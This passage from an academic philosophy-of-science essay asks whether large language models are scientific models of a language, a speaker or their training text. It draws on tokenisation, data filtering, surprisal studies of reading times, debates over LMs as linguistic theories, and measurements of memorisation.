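None of these numbers is the probability of the prefix "un-". A model that used the linguist's division might get the same result from different numbers, such as 0.03 × 0.4 × 0.75. Researchers can compare the 0.009 with English by checking whether "undesired" follows those words about nine times in a thousand. Nothing in English corresponds to the 0.5, so it is surplus structure, a part of the model that stands for nothing in the target. The way the word is split can still affect what the network learns. If "unhappy" begins with the token "un", it shares no token with "undesired", and the network has to learn from their contexts that both words are negative.

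Restricting a model to written text is closer to pure omission. Text lacks the pitch and timing of speech, the speaker's gestures, and the surroundings that determine what words like "this" and "here" refer to. Developers use it because it is abundant and easy to process. Ignoring sound doesn't make a researcher's conclusions false if they are only about writing, but treating word frequencies in web pages as word frequencies in conversation would be a distortion.

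Developers do not use all the text they can find, either. According to Ruyant, they typically remove duplicated paragraphs, texts whose language a program cannot identify, texts that contain blacklisted words such as insults and sexual terms, and "low quality" texts, as scored by similarity to trusted sources such as Wikipedia. They do this to improve performance and to make the product less offensive. Some of the filtering resembles an astronomer's removal of faulty readings, since website menus and footers are hardly evidence about English. But filtering out insults removes part of how people actually use English.

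Filtering the training text omits some sentences and also changes the probabilities of what remains. Suppose that 1,000 sentences in the raw text begin in the same way, and that 100 of them continue with a blacklisted insult and 90 with "friend". The filter deletes the 100. In the remaining 900, the frequency of the insult falls from 10 per cent to zero, and that of "friend" rises from 9 per cent to 10. A language model trained on the filtered text therefore gives the insult too little probability and the other words too much, whereas a dictionary without insults would only be incomplete. Ruyant suspects that filtering also leads models to undervalue constructions associated with particular social groups, which would be a similar distortion but harder to notice.

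The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can take into account at once. GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens. By fixing the window, engineers assume that text before the window makes no difference to the next word, which is false of a novel or a long conversation. They made this assumption to save computation. With full attention, each head calculates a score for every token paired with itself and each earlier token, about 2.1 million scores for 2,048 tokens and 8.4 million for 4,096. The assumption is a Galilean idealisation, and engineers have been relaxing it as hardware and methods improve.

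Developers also stop changing the weights before they release a model, because more training costs money and can alter the model's behaviour, which they would then have to test again. The model therefore captures the English of its training text but not the words and uses that people adopt later. This is an omission if the model is meant to represent English at a given date, but an idealisation if it is meant to represent English as it develops over time. Similarly, Godfrey-Smith counts the constant fitness values in simple models of evolution as idealisations because environments change.

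Another mismatch is that vectors can vary continuously, while English words are separate items. In the toy example where "cat" was (4, 1) and "dog" was (3, 2), the point (3.5, 1.5) lies halfway between them, but there may be no English word at that point. Engineers use continuous numbers because gradient descent works by making small changes, and there are no small steps between the words "cat" and "dog". Ladyman and Nefdt point out that scientists can model the flow of a liquid as either continuous or discrete. A physicist can explain why a continuous model works at large scales although the liquid consists of molecules, but linguists have no comparable explanation for words. Engineers also could not gradually remove the continuity and keep the same training method, which makes it similar to Morrison's infinite number of particles. It is an open question how much of the continuity is surplus,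 because differences in meaning may also be a matter of degree.

The prediction objective leaves out the purposes for which people write. If a model gives "not" a probability of 0.5 in "The bridge is not safe", this adds 0.69 to the total loss before averaging. The same probability for "the" would add just as much, although the writer presumably cares far more about "not". Developers chose this objective because the text already contains the right answers. It also rewards the network for storing anything that helps with prediction, whether or not it belongs to the language. Ruyant notes that a language model can list the planets and report that astronomers excluded Pluto in 2006. People can speak perfect English without knowing this, so the information is surplus in a model of English.

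Fine-tuning is the most deliberate distortion. On the internet, people answer questions with jokes, insults and further questions, and a base model gives some probability to each. Companies want an assistant that answers helpfully, so they adjust the model towards responses that people prefer, often using a second network, called a reward model, that predicts people's ratings. As a result, the fine-tuned model's probabilities differ from the base model's. Ruyant considers whether to count this result as an idealisation that makes the model easier to use, and cites evidence that fine-tuning affects the first layers of the network less than later ones. Linguists with access only to the fine-tuned model may therefore be able to recover some of what it learned in pretraining.

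Developers make a similar choice in the program that draws tokens from the model's list of probabilities. If it always takes the most probable token, the text often starts to repeat itself. If it draws from the whole list, the text soon becomes incoherent. Developers therefore exclude very improbable tokens and set a temperature, a number by which the program divides every score before applying softmax. Scores of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 at a temperature of 1, but 0.98 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5. Word counts from generated text therefore partly reflect these settings.

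Several of the verdicts change if the target is one speaker and not the language of a community:

| Design choice | Relative to public English | Relative to one speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | Adds surplus boundaries inside words | Adds units that the speaker probably does not use |
| Written text only | Omits speech and setting | Omits most of what a child learns from |
| Filtering | Distorts the frequencies of words | Distorts what the speaker has heard and read |
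| Fixed context window | Distorts long texts | Gives exact recall inside the window and none outside |
| Frozen weights | Omits later change | Describes a speaker who never learns |
| Continuous vectors | Adds points that match no word | Unclear, since brains also have graded activity |
| Prediction objective | Omits purposes and adds facts | Replaces the speaker's aims with guessing |
| Fine-tuning | Distorts how people respond | Replaces the speaker's habits with an assistant's |

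A more capable language model can be a less accurate model of a speaker. Ladyman and Nefdt cite a review by Greta Tuckute and colleagues that lists the limits of human memory among the features language models lack. A longer context window reduces the distortion of long texts, but it makes the model's memory even less like a person's. The same change may therefore remove an idealisation if the model represents a community's language, but add one if it represents an individual speaker.

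Weisberg's three categories fit some of these choices better than others. The context window is a Galilean idealisation, and a linguist who trains several models on different texts could be practising multiple-models idealisation. Hardly anything about a network with billions of parameters is minimalist. Fine-tuning fits none of the categories well, because companies distort the model on purpose but not to learn about language.

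### What newer systems put back

Some of these omissions are smaller in current systems. Systems that accept images have access to part of the setting that text leaves out. Transcribing a recording before the language model receives it removes the tone of voice, but OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, could process the sound directly. Researchers have also trained networks on input closer to a child's. Ladyman and Nefdt describe a study in which Wai Keen Vong and colleagues fitted a child with a head-mounted camera and trained a network on the images and the words spoken at the time.

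Tools partly make up for frozen weights. A system that searches the web can add today's news to its input, so the state of the world can affect what it writes, as Ladyman and Nefdt note. The weights stay the same, so the next conversation starts without that information unless the system searches again or has saved it. Context windows have also grown, to a million tokens in several current models. But a model that processes images and uses a search engine typically still divides its text into tokens, and developers still filter its training data and fine-tune it to be an assistant.

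Restoring something that was left out can also require changes to the rest of the model. When developers train an existing language model further on images, they usually change weights that it also uses for text, so they have to check whether it still handles text as well as before. Changing the tokeniser is harder still, because the network learned its vectors for the old tokens and engineers have to retrain at least part of it. These are clear cases of what Knuuttila and Morgan call recomposing and reformulating.

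Luo and Chua's looser standard offers linguists a more practical check. They could train two small models that differ only in whether their training text was filtered, and compare the probabilities the models assign to the constructions they want to study. If the results barely differ, the linguists have some reason to disregard the filter for those constructions, even though neither model contains everything about English. They can do the same with two tokenisers. Such checks are rarely possible with the largest commercial models, because few people outside the companies have the data or computing power to retrain them.

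### Learned abstraction

Engineers made all the choices described so far, but training also discards some information and groups other information together, without anyone deciding which. Llama 3.1 has far too few weights to hold all its training text word for word, so training has to compress it, and researchers learn how only by examining the network afterwards. It is disputable whether this is abstraction in the same sense as leaving Mercury's magnetic field out of a model.

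The best case for saying yes comes from research on images. In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), Buckner argues that deep convolutional networks, which are designed to recognise images, perform "transformational abstraction". He begins with John Locke's claim, made in 1690, that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this because nobody can picture such a triangle. Buckner suggests that the general idea could be a region in a space of possible perceptions, rather than a picture, after a series of transformations has brought different triangles close together and moved squares away from them.

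A convolutional network does this in stages. Some units detect a simple feature, such as a vertical edge, at particular positions in the image. Others combine the outputs of neighbouring detectors, often by taking the largest. If four neighbouring detectors output 0, 0.9, 0 and 0, the largest is 0.9. If the edge moves one place to the right, they output 0, 0, 0.9 and 0, and the largest is still 0.9, so the result no longer depends on the edge's exact position. After many such stages, the network can respond similarly to a chair seen from the front and a chair seen from behind, although the two images have little in common. Buckner calls differences of position, size and angle "nuisance variation", and describes abstraction as a growing tolerance of them.

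Buckner contrasts this with the AI research that the roboticist Rodney Brooks criticised in 1991. Brooks complained that researchers did the abstraction themselves, by deciding how to describe a scene, and left the program little to do except search. A convolutional network learns to do much of the abstraction during training. Buckner is not writing about language models, but there is some evidence that they do something similar. Ruyant cites work by Christopher Manning and colleagues, who found that particular attention heads in BERT, a language model from Google, respond to particular grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its direct object. To that extent, BERT groups sentences by their grammar even when their words differ.

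The case against treating a language model's distortions as idealisations starts from Weisberg's definition, on which idealisation is intentional. An astronomer who treats Mercury as a point for convenience is idealising, while one who believes that Mercury is a point is mistaken, even if both use the same equations. The astronomer who idealises knows roughly how large the distortion is and when it will start to matter, and can also state which parts of the model stand for what and how accurate they must be, which Weisberg calls a construal. By contrast, Ruyant notes that no modeller sets the parameters of a language model with an interpretation in mind. If the model leaves out some distinction in English, no one decided that it was safe to leave out.

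The two sides are partly talking about different things. Knuuttila and Morgan observe that philosophers use "idealization" both for a process of making models and for a quality of finished models. Buckner also describes a process, but one that takes place in networks and brains, and he claims it produces general categories. He does not claim that the network is a scientist's abstract description of chairs. If an intention to simplify were necessary, many ordinary scientific models would also fail the test, because their makers started with something simple and never simplified anything.

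It seems reasonable to treat abstraction and idealisation differently. Abstraction is omission, which does not require an intention. A map without footpaths omits them whether the mapmaker decided to leave them out or never knew about them. A network can therefore omit features of English even if nobody planned it. Idealisation requires someone who knows that a feature is false, because otherwise the feature is just an error. On this view, a false regularity that a network has picked up is an error until a researcher finds it and decides that it does no harm.

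A modeller who deliberately omits something can usually justify the omission, having judged it irrelevant to the question at hand. Training provides no such justification, because gradient descent tends to neglect whatever contributes little to the loss, whether or not it is relevant. Suppose a rare grammatical construction affects one token in a million, and the model's loss on that token is 5 higher than it needs to be. This raises the average loss by only 0.000005, so training puts almost no pressure on the network to get the construction right. A linguist might still care about it more than about a thousand common phrases, because rival theories of grammar differ on it.

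Modellers can deliberately adopt an omission that training produced. Prandtl left friction out of part of his equations only after he had seen that it was negligible there. Linguists could likewise discover that a network ignores some distinction, find evidence that the distinction is irrelevant to their question, and keep using the network with that in mind. Without such evidence, they cannot tell whether the network has left out an irrelevant detail or failed to capture a relevant part of the language.

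## Is a language model an autonomous mediator?

A language model does fairly well on two of Morgan and Morrison's four elements, construction and function. Whether it represents anything depends on who uses it and how. Much of what people have learned from building and altering language models is about the networks themselves.

### Construction

The ingredients of a language model are as mixed as those of Frisch's model of the business cycle. Linguistics supplied little beyond the distributional hypothesis. The loss function comes from information theory, and the transformer comes from engineers working to improve machine translation in 2017. Nearly all the detail comes from the training text; engineers don't specify what a noun is or that English verbs agree with their subjects.

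Baroni (2021), in *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, describes an experiment by Kharitonov and Chaabouni which suggests that a network's design, as well as its training data, shapes what it learns. They trained four kinds of network on a handful of examples: aabaa gives b, bbabb gives a, aaaaa gives a, and bbbbb gives b. Two rules fit these examples, "give the middle letter" and "give the third letter". They then tested the networks on aaabaaa, whose middle letter is b and whose third letter is a. A transformer strongly favoured the middle letter, as did an LSTM (an older design that reads one token at a time) with attention added. An LSTM without attention and a convolutional network strongly favoured the third letter. All four had the same data, so the difference came from their designs. A full-sized language model has vastly more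 data, but where that data fits more than one rule, the model's design still affects which one it learns.

A language model's independence from theory is easier to establish, because the network contains almost no linguistic theory. If a mediator must connect theory with the world, the network may be too independent, with no theory to connect. But Morgan and Morrison require only that an instrument of investigation represent some aspect of the world, some aspect of a theory, or both. A network that represents a language or a reader would therefore qualify without representing any theory. Lotka and Volterra had no theory of predation either. Researchers can also apply a theory to the finished network, as some of the most productive work with language models does.

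### Models or theories?

Baroni draws a bolder conclusion from the experiment with the letters. Since different designs generalise differently from the same data, none of them is a blank slate, and he proposes treating an untrained design as a general theory that defines a space of possible grammars. The same network trained on English would be a grammar of English, which predicts the sentences an idealised speaker would accept. Baroni was trying to explain why theoretical linguists took so little notice of neural networks. Of 514 publications that cited a well-known 2016 study of grammar in such networks, he counted only 6 from theoretical linguistics. He thinks this is because researchers had presented networks as blank slates, useful only for showing what a learner without innate knowledge could pick up from text.

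He and his colleagues had already tested such predictions. They gave LSTMs sentence openings, such as "The kid near the toys in the boxes", and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are". The networks predicted the right form with high accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. They also handled nonsense sentences, such as ones about a singing carrot.

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi also regards language models as linguistic theories. According to Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language using Large Language Models*, Piantadosi's reasons are that they are precise, make predictions and fit well with neuroscience and psychology. Grindrod disagrees because a theory should explain as well as predict, and a language model directly predicts the next word of a text, which no linguist is trying to build a theory of. The network may contain explanations of grammar, but somebody has to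 extract them. He therefore considers a language model to be a scientific model, which stands in for a language, and linguists still have to construct the theory. Ladyman and Nefdt also think that language models can contribute to linguistic theory but are not theories themselves.

Grindrod's position seems right. Prandtl's water tunnel correctly showed how water flows past an obstacle, but Prandtl still had to work out the equations. Similarly, if a linguist discovers why transformers favour the middle letter and states the reason as a general principle, that principle is the candidate theory, and the network is what the linguist studied to find it.

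Baroni admits that researchers do not yet treat networks as theories. Linguists expect a theory to predict unexamined patterns, whereas most tests of networks concern familiar ones such as agreement. Researchers also change designs without giving a linguistic reason, although anyone who considered a design a theory of language would want an argument for abandoning it. At a 2018 workshop on analysing neural networks, 12 of the 13 relevant papers studied LSTMs. Two years later, all nine relevant papers studied transformers, and none explained the choice.

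### Function

The best example of a language model at work as a scientific instrument is the measurement of how predictable words are. The quantity that researchers calculate is called surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word given context)

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits. The training loss is the average surprisal over a text, apart from the base of the logarithm.

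Linguists have used surprisal to test language models for grammatical knowledge. In 2018 Ethan Wilcox and colleagues gave two LSTM language models sentences such as "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise". Here "what" is a filler, which stands for the missing object of "devoured", and the object's usual place is a gap. If "that" replaces "what", nothing fills the gap and the sentence is ungrammatical. A network that has learned this dependency should give "at" a lower surprisal in the sentence with "what" than in the one with "that". If the surprisal falls from 10 bits to 6 (invented figures), the network makes "at" 16 times more probable. Wilcox and colleagues found effects of this kind even over long stretches of text, and the networks had also learned some of the restrictions on where gaps can occur. The networks are long out of date, but the study is still instructive for how it divided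 the work. The researchers used linguistic theory to choose the sentences and predict the results, and took the surprisal values from the networks.

Psychologists use surprisal, the negative log probability of a word given its context, to study reading. John Hale in 2001 and Roger Levy in 2008 developed a theory that the difficulty of a word is proportional to its surprisal. Just as Newton's laws do not specify where Mercury is, the theory does not specify these probabilities, but a language model can supply them.

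On a rival view, readers prepare for likely words in advance, and the time they save is proportional to the word's probability. The two views disagree most about improbable words. A word's surprisal rises by 3 bits when its probability drops from 1/8 to 1/64, and by another 3 bits when it drops from 1/64 to 1/512. If reading time is linear in surprisal, both drops slow the reader equally, but if it is linear in probability, the first drop adds eight times as much reading time as the second.

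To decide between them, psychologists need good estimates of small probabilities. In the traditional method, the cloze task, people guess the next word, but matching the precision of a language model would take millions of guesses for each context. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, therefore calculated surprisal with five language models: a table of word sequences, a model based on a grammar, GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-3. They compared the results with over 2.2 million measurements from six sets of English reading data, allowing for other influences such as word length and frequency. When they fitted a curve that could take any shape, reading time rose roughly in a straight line with surprisal. A straight line also predicted data held back from the fitting better than the alternatives, which favours the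 theory of Hale and Levy.

The main evidence for the rival view came from a 2021 experiment in which Brothers and Kuperberg had people read specially constructed sentences. FORRT's *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat it. In 2026 Buggy and colleagues tracked readers' eye movements on the same materials and found that difficulty followed surprisal instead.

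Shain and colleagues also found that the smallest version of GPT-2 predicted reading times better than GPT-3, which has over a thousand times as many parameters and is much better at predicting text. The choice of model affected the main result, because a steeper curve fitted best with GPT-3's probabilities. They gave more weight to GPT-2 because it fitted the reading data better overall. This choice did not presuppose the curve's shape, since GPT-2 also did best when the curve was free to take any shape. They added that GPT-3's training text, which is not public, might have included the passages people read, making those passages look too predictable. Such leakage is apparently not the general reason why larger models predict reading times less well, according to *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal Is Not Due to Data Leakage* (2025).

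*Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extends this pattern to brain imaging. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) summarises one explanation, which is that larger models are trained on so much text that they predict rare words far better than people can, and so underestimate how long people take to read them.

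Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, suggest instead that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics, such as how often a word occurs and how often it follows the word before it. The eyes usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, probably too soon for the reader to have combined everything earlier in the sentence into a full interpretation. They tested this explanation with the Pythia models, whose developers saved copies at many points during training. Earlier work had found that the fit to reading times peaks after about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens and then declines. Michaelov and Levy found that the fit is generally best when a model's surprisals most resemble those from a simple count of short word sequences. With further training, the model uses more of the context and becomes less like a person reading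 quickly.

Surprisal also does not capture some kinds of difficulty. In the sentence "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion", readers tend to assume that the hiker found the dog, until they reach "was". Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading sentences like this and compared them with 409 sets of surprisal estimates. When readers carried on to the next word, the ambiguity had added about 17 milliseconds at the critical word, and GPT-2's surprisals predicted 12. But when readers looked back, as they often did, the ambiguity added 584 milliseconds at the following word, including the time spent rereading, and no model predicted more than 29.

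A better model is unlikely to close this gap. Timkey and colleagues' most generous estimate is that each bit of surprisal adds 12.4 milliseconds to this measure. At that rate, a delay of 584 milliseconds would require a difference of 47 bits between the ambiguous sentence and its unambiguous counterpart, but the highest surprisal that the model behind the estimate assigned to any word in the test sentences was 25 bits. Models with more parameters and more training data did worse, predicting smaller effects. Timkey and colleagues conclude that looking back reflects detecting and repairing a mistaken analysis, a separate process from prediction.

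This result shows the range over which the instrument works, and it came from comparing the model with readers in detail. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, object that many psychologists are less careful and calculate surprisal with dozens of language models as if these were interchangeable. In their tests, the final probabilities of GPT-2 and a small Pythia model correlated at 0.92, but the probability of the eventual word rose gradually from layer to layer in Pythia and changed sharply at the end in GPT-2. Hale's original work used an explicit grammar, so anyone could see what it assumed about sentence structure. A transformer also relies on some internal representation of the sentence, but its users seldom know what that representation is.

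For measurement alone, not knowing how a language model works may not matter much. A mercury thermometer and an electronic one work differently, but a cook can use either if they give the same readings. Ladyman and Nefdt, following the historian Hasok Chang, point out that people had precise thermometers decades before they had a successful theory of temperature. But GPT-2 and GPT-3 produce curves of different shapes, and to find out why, psychologists would need to know more about how each network computes its numbers. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues are also right that a good fit to reading times does not explain how people read.

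Boge would deny that a language model measures readers. He requires a measuring instrument to change because the thing it measures changes, and a network with frozen weights does not respond to a reader's eye movements. It does respond to the text, since replacing one word alters the surprisal of the next. On his criterion, a language model could at most measure how predictable a text is relative to the model's training, and psychologists have to infer the reader's difficulty from that. The model still has a function of the kind Morgan and Morrison describe, because researchers use it to test a theory against the world, and neither the theory nor the reading data could have supplied the word probabilities.

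### Representation

A balance represents an economy only when someone decides what its parts stand for, as Irving Fisher did when he let the purse stand for money and the goods for trade. Likewise, a language model represents something only when someone uses it to do so. People who use GPT-2 to write advertisements don't take it to stand for anything, but Shain and colleagues let its probabilities stand for a reader's expectations and checked how closely the two correspond.

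This kind of representation is limited because it covers only the network's output. Grindrod considers an interpretation in which a language model's inputs and outputs represent patterns in text production, but nothing inside the model represents anything. He regards this as the minimal option and would prefer to match internal features to the conventions of a language, which could help explain why people write as they do.

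*Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) presents the difficulty as a dilemma. Some accounts of representation require researchers to interpret the parts of a model, which they generally don't do with ordinary deep networks. Other accounts require only that people use the model to draw conclusions about its target. Ordinary networks meet this requirement more easily, but these accounts risk making representation trivial. The paper proposes building theoretical assumptions into the network's design. Timkey and colleagues included networks of roughly this type, called recurrent neural network grammars, which learn from sentences together with their grammatical structure. This design makes it clearer what parts of the networks stand for, but the networks explained rereading no better than the others.

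Morgan and Morrison require only that a representation be a partial rendering, so a language model can qualify. But training alone doesn't make it represent a reader or a language. A researcher has to choose the target and find out how well the model matches it.

### Learning

Morgan and Morrison say that people learn from a model first by building it. Grindrod's example is BERT, which Google researchers trained to fill in missing words and to judge whether one passage directly followed another. In 2019 Yinhan Liu and colleagues found that the second task made the model worse at a range of language tests, including judging whether sentences are grammatical and working out what pronouns refer to. They dropped that task, made other improvements such as training on more text, and called the result RoBERTa.

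The developers had combined two plausible ingredients and discovered that they did not work well together, as Morgan and Morrison would expect. It is less clear what this showed about English. It may mean that knowing how passages follow one another contributes little to grammar, or only that the exercise was badly designed. BERT's developers had taken the wrong continuations from elsewhere in the collection, so the network could often reject them because the topic had changed.

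The letter experiment is more informative because the researchers changed one thing at a time. When they added attention to an LSTM and kept the examples the same, its preference changed from the third letter to the middle one. This shows how a learner's design affects the rules it picks up, and the finding may hold for learners other than these networks.

People also learn by manipulating a finished model. Ladyman and Nefdt compare this with research on aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Linguists cannot damage a speaker's brain, so they study injuries that have already occurred. With a network, they can switch off a component themselves, which is called ablation. Suppose, again with invented figures, that after "The kid near the toys in the boxes" a model gives "is" a probability of 0.6 and "are" 0.1, and that with one attention head switched off, each gets 0.3. The head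 evidently helps the model make the verb agree with "kid". The researcher can then turn it back on and try another, or replace its output with what it produces when the sentence begins with "The kids".

Such an experiment shows what the head does in that network. To conclude anything about speakers of English, the researcher also needs a reason to think that they resemble the network in the relevant respect. Futrell (2026) cites a precedent from vision research, where networks trained to classify photographs develop edge detectors in their first layer. This finding contributed to an explanation of why animals detect edges, in terms of what vision is for, the statistics of natural images and the efficient use of resources, even though the networks don't capture everything about vision. Futrell hopes that language models can help linguists in the same way, as systems to compare with people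 and not as replacements for theories of human language.

He and Kyle Mahowald make the case at length in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026). In *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) objects to their claim that language models "serve as model systems". He uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry it out. Resnik thinks the claim is clearly false for the physical parts, poorly motivated for the procedure and problematic for what the system computes. The reading studies give him some support, since the networks match people in one respect and diverge from them in others. But such differences can make a system useful for comparison. Timkey and colleagues had good evidence that rereading involves something besides prediction because systems that only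 predict failed to account for it.

### Commercial products

An obvious objection is that companies build language models to sell them, not to learn about language. Radoslaw Cichy and Daniel Kaiser argued in 2019 that deep networks are scientific models, which researchers use in much the same way as traditional mathematical ones. They also valued networks for exploration, as a source of new hypotheses. Ladyman and Nefdt agree that such networks are scientific models but doubt the comparison with traditional models, because engineers and companies have other goals.

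Whether a language model is an autonomous mediator does not depend on its makers' goals. As Grindrod mentions, the economist Richard Goodwin used Lotka and Volterra's equations in 1967 to represent employment and the workers' share of national income. Nobody had written the equations for that purpose, and all that mattered was whether they suited it. Cichy and Kaiser's claim is likewise about how scientists use networks, so it is compatible with any motive their makers had.

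But commercial goals affect how suitable a network is. Companies fine-tune their models to be friendly and avoid certain topics, and they often keep the training data secret. Grindrod deals with this by considering an idealised language model without any commercial bias and asking whether it could play a part in linguistics. This is a reasonable way to establish what is possible, but a linguist who experiments on a commercial chatbot cannot assume that the results would hold for the idealised model.

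Fortunately, linguists have networks that come close to it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the Pythia models so that researchers could study how language models develop as they train. The models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, they have not been fine-tuned as assistants, and anyone can examine the copies saved during training. Timkey and colleagues used 152 of these copies, and Michaelov and Levy compared the models with word counts from the models' training text. Neither study would have been possible with GPT-3. Open models are less capable than the best commercial ones, but this is no disadvantage for predicting reading times.

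In his 2026 blog post *What Language Models Don't Do For Us*, Carchidi accepts that one can separate the science from the industry in principle but thinks it nearly impossible in practice, because commercial excitement determines what academics pay attention to. Baroni's count of workshop papers supports him, since it shows that researchers switched to transformers when industry did. This is a good reason to distrust the choice of research topics, but it does not undermine a result such as that of Timkey and colleagues, who tested six families of models, including LSTMs, and found much the same pattern in all of them.

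### What the account excludes

Some things fail to be models on Morgan and Morrison's account, even though they give no criteria for being one. The text that engineers use to train a language model is a body of data, so it lacks the required independence from data. A phone's word suggestions fail because the people who accept them are not using them to investigate anything.

But the account excludes few models and doesn't rank those it includes. A table of how often each word follows another is barely more than a summary of a text, and by Morgan and Morrison's standards it is much less autonomous than a transformer. Yet the surprisals that Michaelov and Levy calculated from such counts correlated with reading times, and transformers generally fitted the reading times best when their own surprisals were closest to these. Nobody used reading times to make either the table or the transformers,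 so their agreement with readers is informative. If engineers had trained a network on the same readers' eye movements, a close match would have meant very little. The independence that matters is therefore independence from the evidence used to test the model, and this can differ from one study to the next.

A network is therefore a mediator only when someone uses it as one. A copy of GPT-2 is a mediator when a psychologist uses it to test a theory of reading, but not when someone uses it to generate text for a website. Showing that language models can pass Morgan and Morrison's test removes the objection that they are the wrong kind of thing to be scientific models. The result is modest, however, because a two-column table of word frequencies could also pass.

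## What could a language model be a model of?

Anyone who uses a language model as a scientific model has to choose a target. Most of the discussion concerns four candidates: the model's training text, a public language such as English, the linguistic competence of an individual speaker, and the "modal structure" of language, Ladyman and Nefdt's term for the pattern of what is possible, likely or necessary in it. The same network can model one of these well and another poorly.

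### The training text

The most cautious proposal is that a language model is a model only of its training text. Veres (2021), in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, wants to replace the term "language model" with "corpus model", a corpus being a collection of texts. Some researchers had taken the success of neural networks as evidence that human languages don't depend on grammatical rules of the kind linguists write down. Veres replies that the same sort of network also writes programs in languages such as Python. GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, made syntax errors in only about 3 per cent of its attempts at a set of introductory programming problems, though it solved few of them. Python has a grammar, because its designers wrote one, so a network's success with a language is not evidence that the language lacks a grammar.

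This is a good argument against a hasty conclusion about grammar, but it does little to show that networks model only their corpus. A network that writes valid programs nobody has written before has learned regularities that hold outside its training text, whatever form they take inside the network.

Veres bases a better argument on how developers choose data. GPT-3's developers found that unfiltered web pages gave worse results than pages they had selected partly for their similarity to books. He reasons that if the choice of text changes what the network does, the network models that text. He also accuses the field of inconsistency. Defenders of statistical methods say that linguists should study how people really use language, mistakes included, but developers discard untidy text by comparing it with Wikipedia, and so rely on an unstated standard of good English.

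In a 2023 *New Yorker* article, the writer Ted Chiang likened ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG file saves space by discarding some of a picture's detail. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij similarly regards a language model as a convenient summary of data that does not explain why the data have the pattern they do.

Grindrod replies that developers take trouble to stop a network from merely reproducing its text. They set part of the text aside as a validation set, which they don't train on, and regularly measure the loss on it. Suppose the average loss is 2.0 on the training text and 2.1 on the validation set. If more training lowers the first figure to 1.5 and raises the second to 2.6, the network is learning peculiarities of the training text, which engineers call overfitting. They also discourage large weights. In the simplest version of this technique, weight decay, training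 minimises

L + λ Σ w²

where L is the usual loss, the sum runs over all the weights w, and λ is a small number that the developers choose. If λ is 0.01, a weight of 3 adds 0.09 to the total, so it is worth having only if it lowers the loss by more than that. A network that could recite its training text but predict nothing else would be a perfect copy and, by these standards, a failure.

According to Grindrod, the network's real task is to predict an "ultimate corpus" of all the texts that people could produce in the language, of which the training text is a small sample. Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a blog post about Chiang's article, similarly treats everything people have written as one random example of what they could have written. In the post's analogy, training removes the randomness, as a manufacturer removes water from orange juice to make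 concentrate, and generating text puts some randomness back.

One difficulty with taking the ultimate corpus as the target is that the frequencies of its sentences depend on what people have reason to write. English permits both "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is saffron", but it doesn't determine how often each is written. So a network's success in predicting new text shows that it has learned what writers of such text tend to write, but conclusions about their language require further argument.

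A validation set also cannot reveal a bias that it shares with the training text. If developers have filtered an insult out of both, the network can perform equally well on each even though its estimate of how often people use the word is badly wrong. Grindrod's reply therefore depends on his proviso that the training text be representative, and developers' filtering often makes it less so. Ladyman and Nefdt point out that a model with an inherited bias can still be an approximate model of people's writing in general. Similarly, cosmologists build statistical models of data from telescopes, and these still count as models of the universe even though some of their features come from the instruments.

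Recent measurements of memorisation test the reply more directly. It is hard to tell from output alone whether a network has memorised something, because a model that correctly gives 2 to the power of 100 may have stored the answer or calculated it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore compared each network with a larger reference model trained on much more text. They counted a passage as memorised to the extent that the network predicted it better than the reference model did. If the surprisals of a passage's tokens add up to 150 bits for the reference model and 10 bits for the network, the network has memorised 140 bits about the passage. If both totals are 10 bits, it has memorised nothing by this measure, since the passage is easy for any good model to predict.

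Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on random strings, which contain no general pattern to learn, to measure how much a network can memorise. The networks stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits in a different set-up, but also found that capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Even at the higher rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store only about 29 billion bits. Meta trained a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, or about 520 tokens for each bit of capacity. When Morris and colleagues used real text instead, the networks memorised it until they ran out of capacity. With still more text, they memorised less and began to learn patterns that held across many passages.

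There are exceptions. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave 14 models 50-token passages from throughout 200 books and calculated the probability that each model would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent. This is a strict threshold, because it requires a typical probability of about 87 per cent for each token. If each token had a probability of 50 per cent, the probability of the whole passage would be about one in a quadrillion. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, and it reproduced the Harry Potter book almost word for word when given only the first few words.

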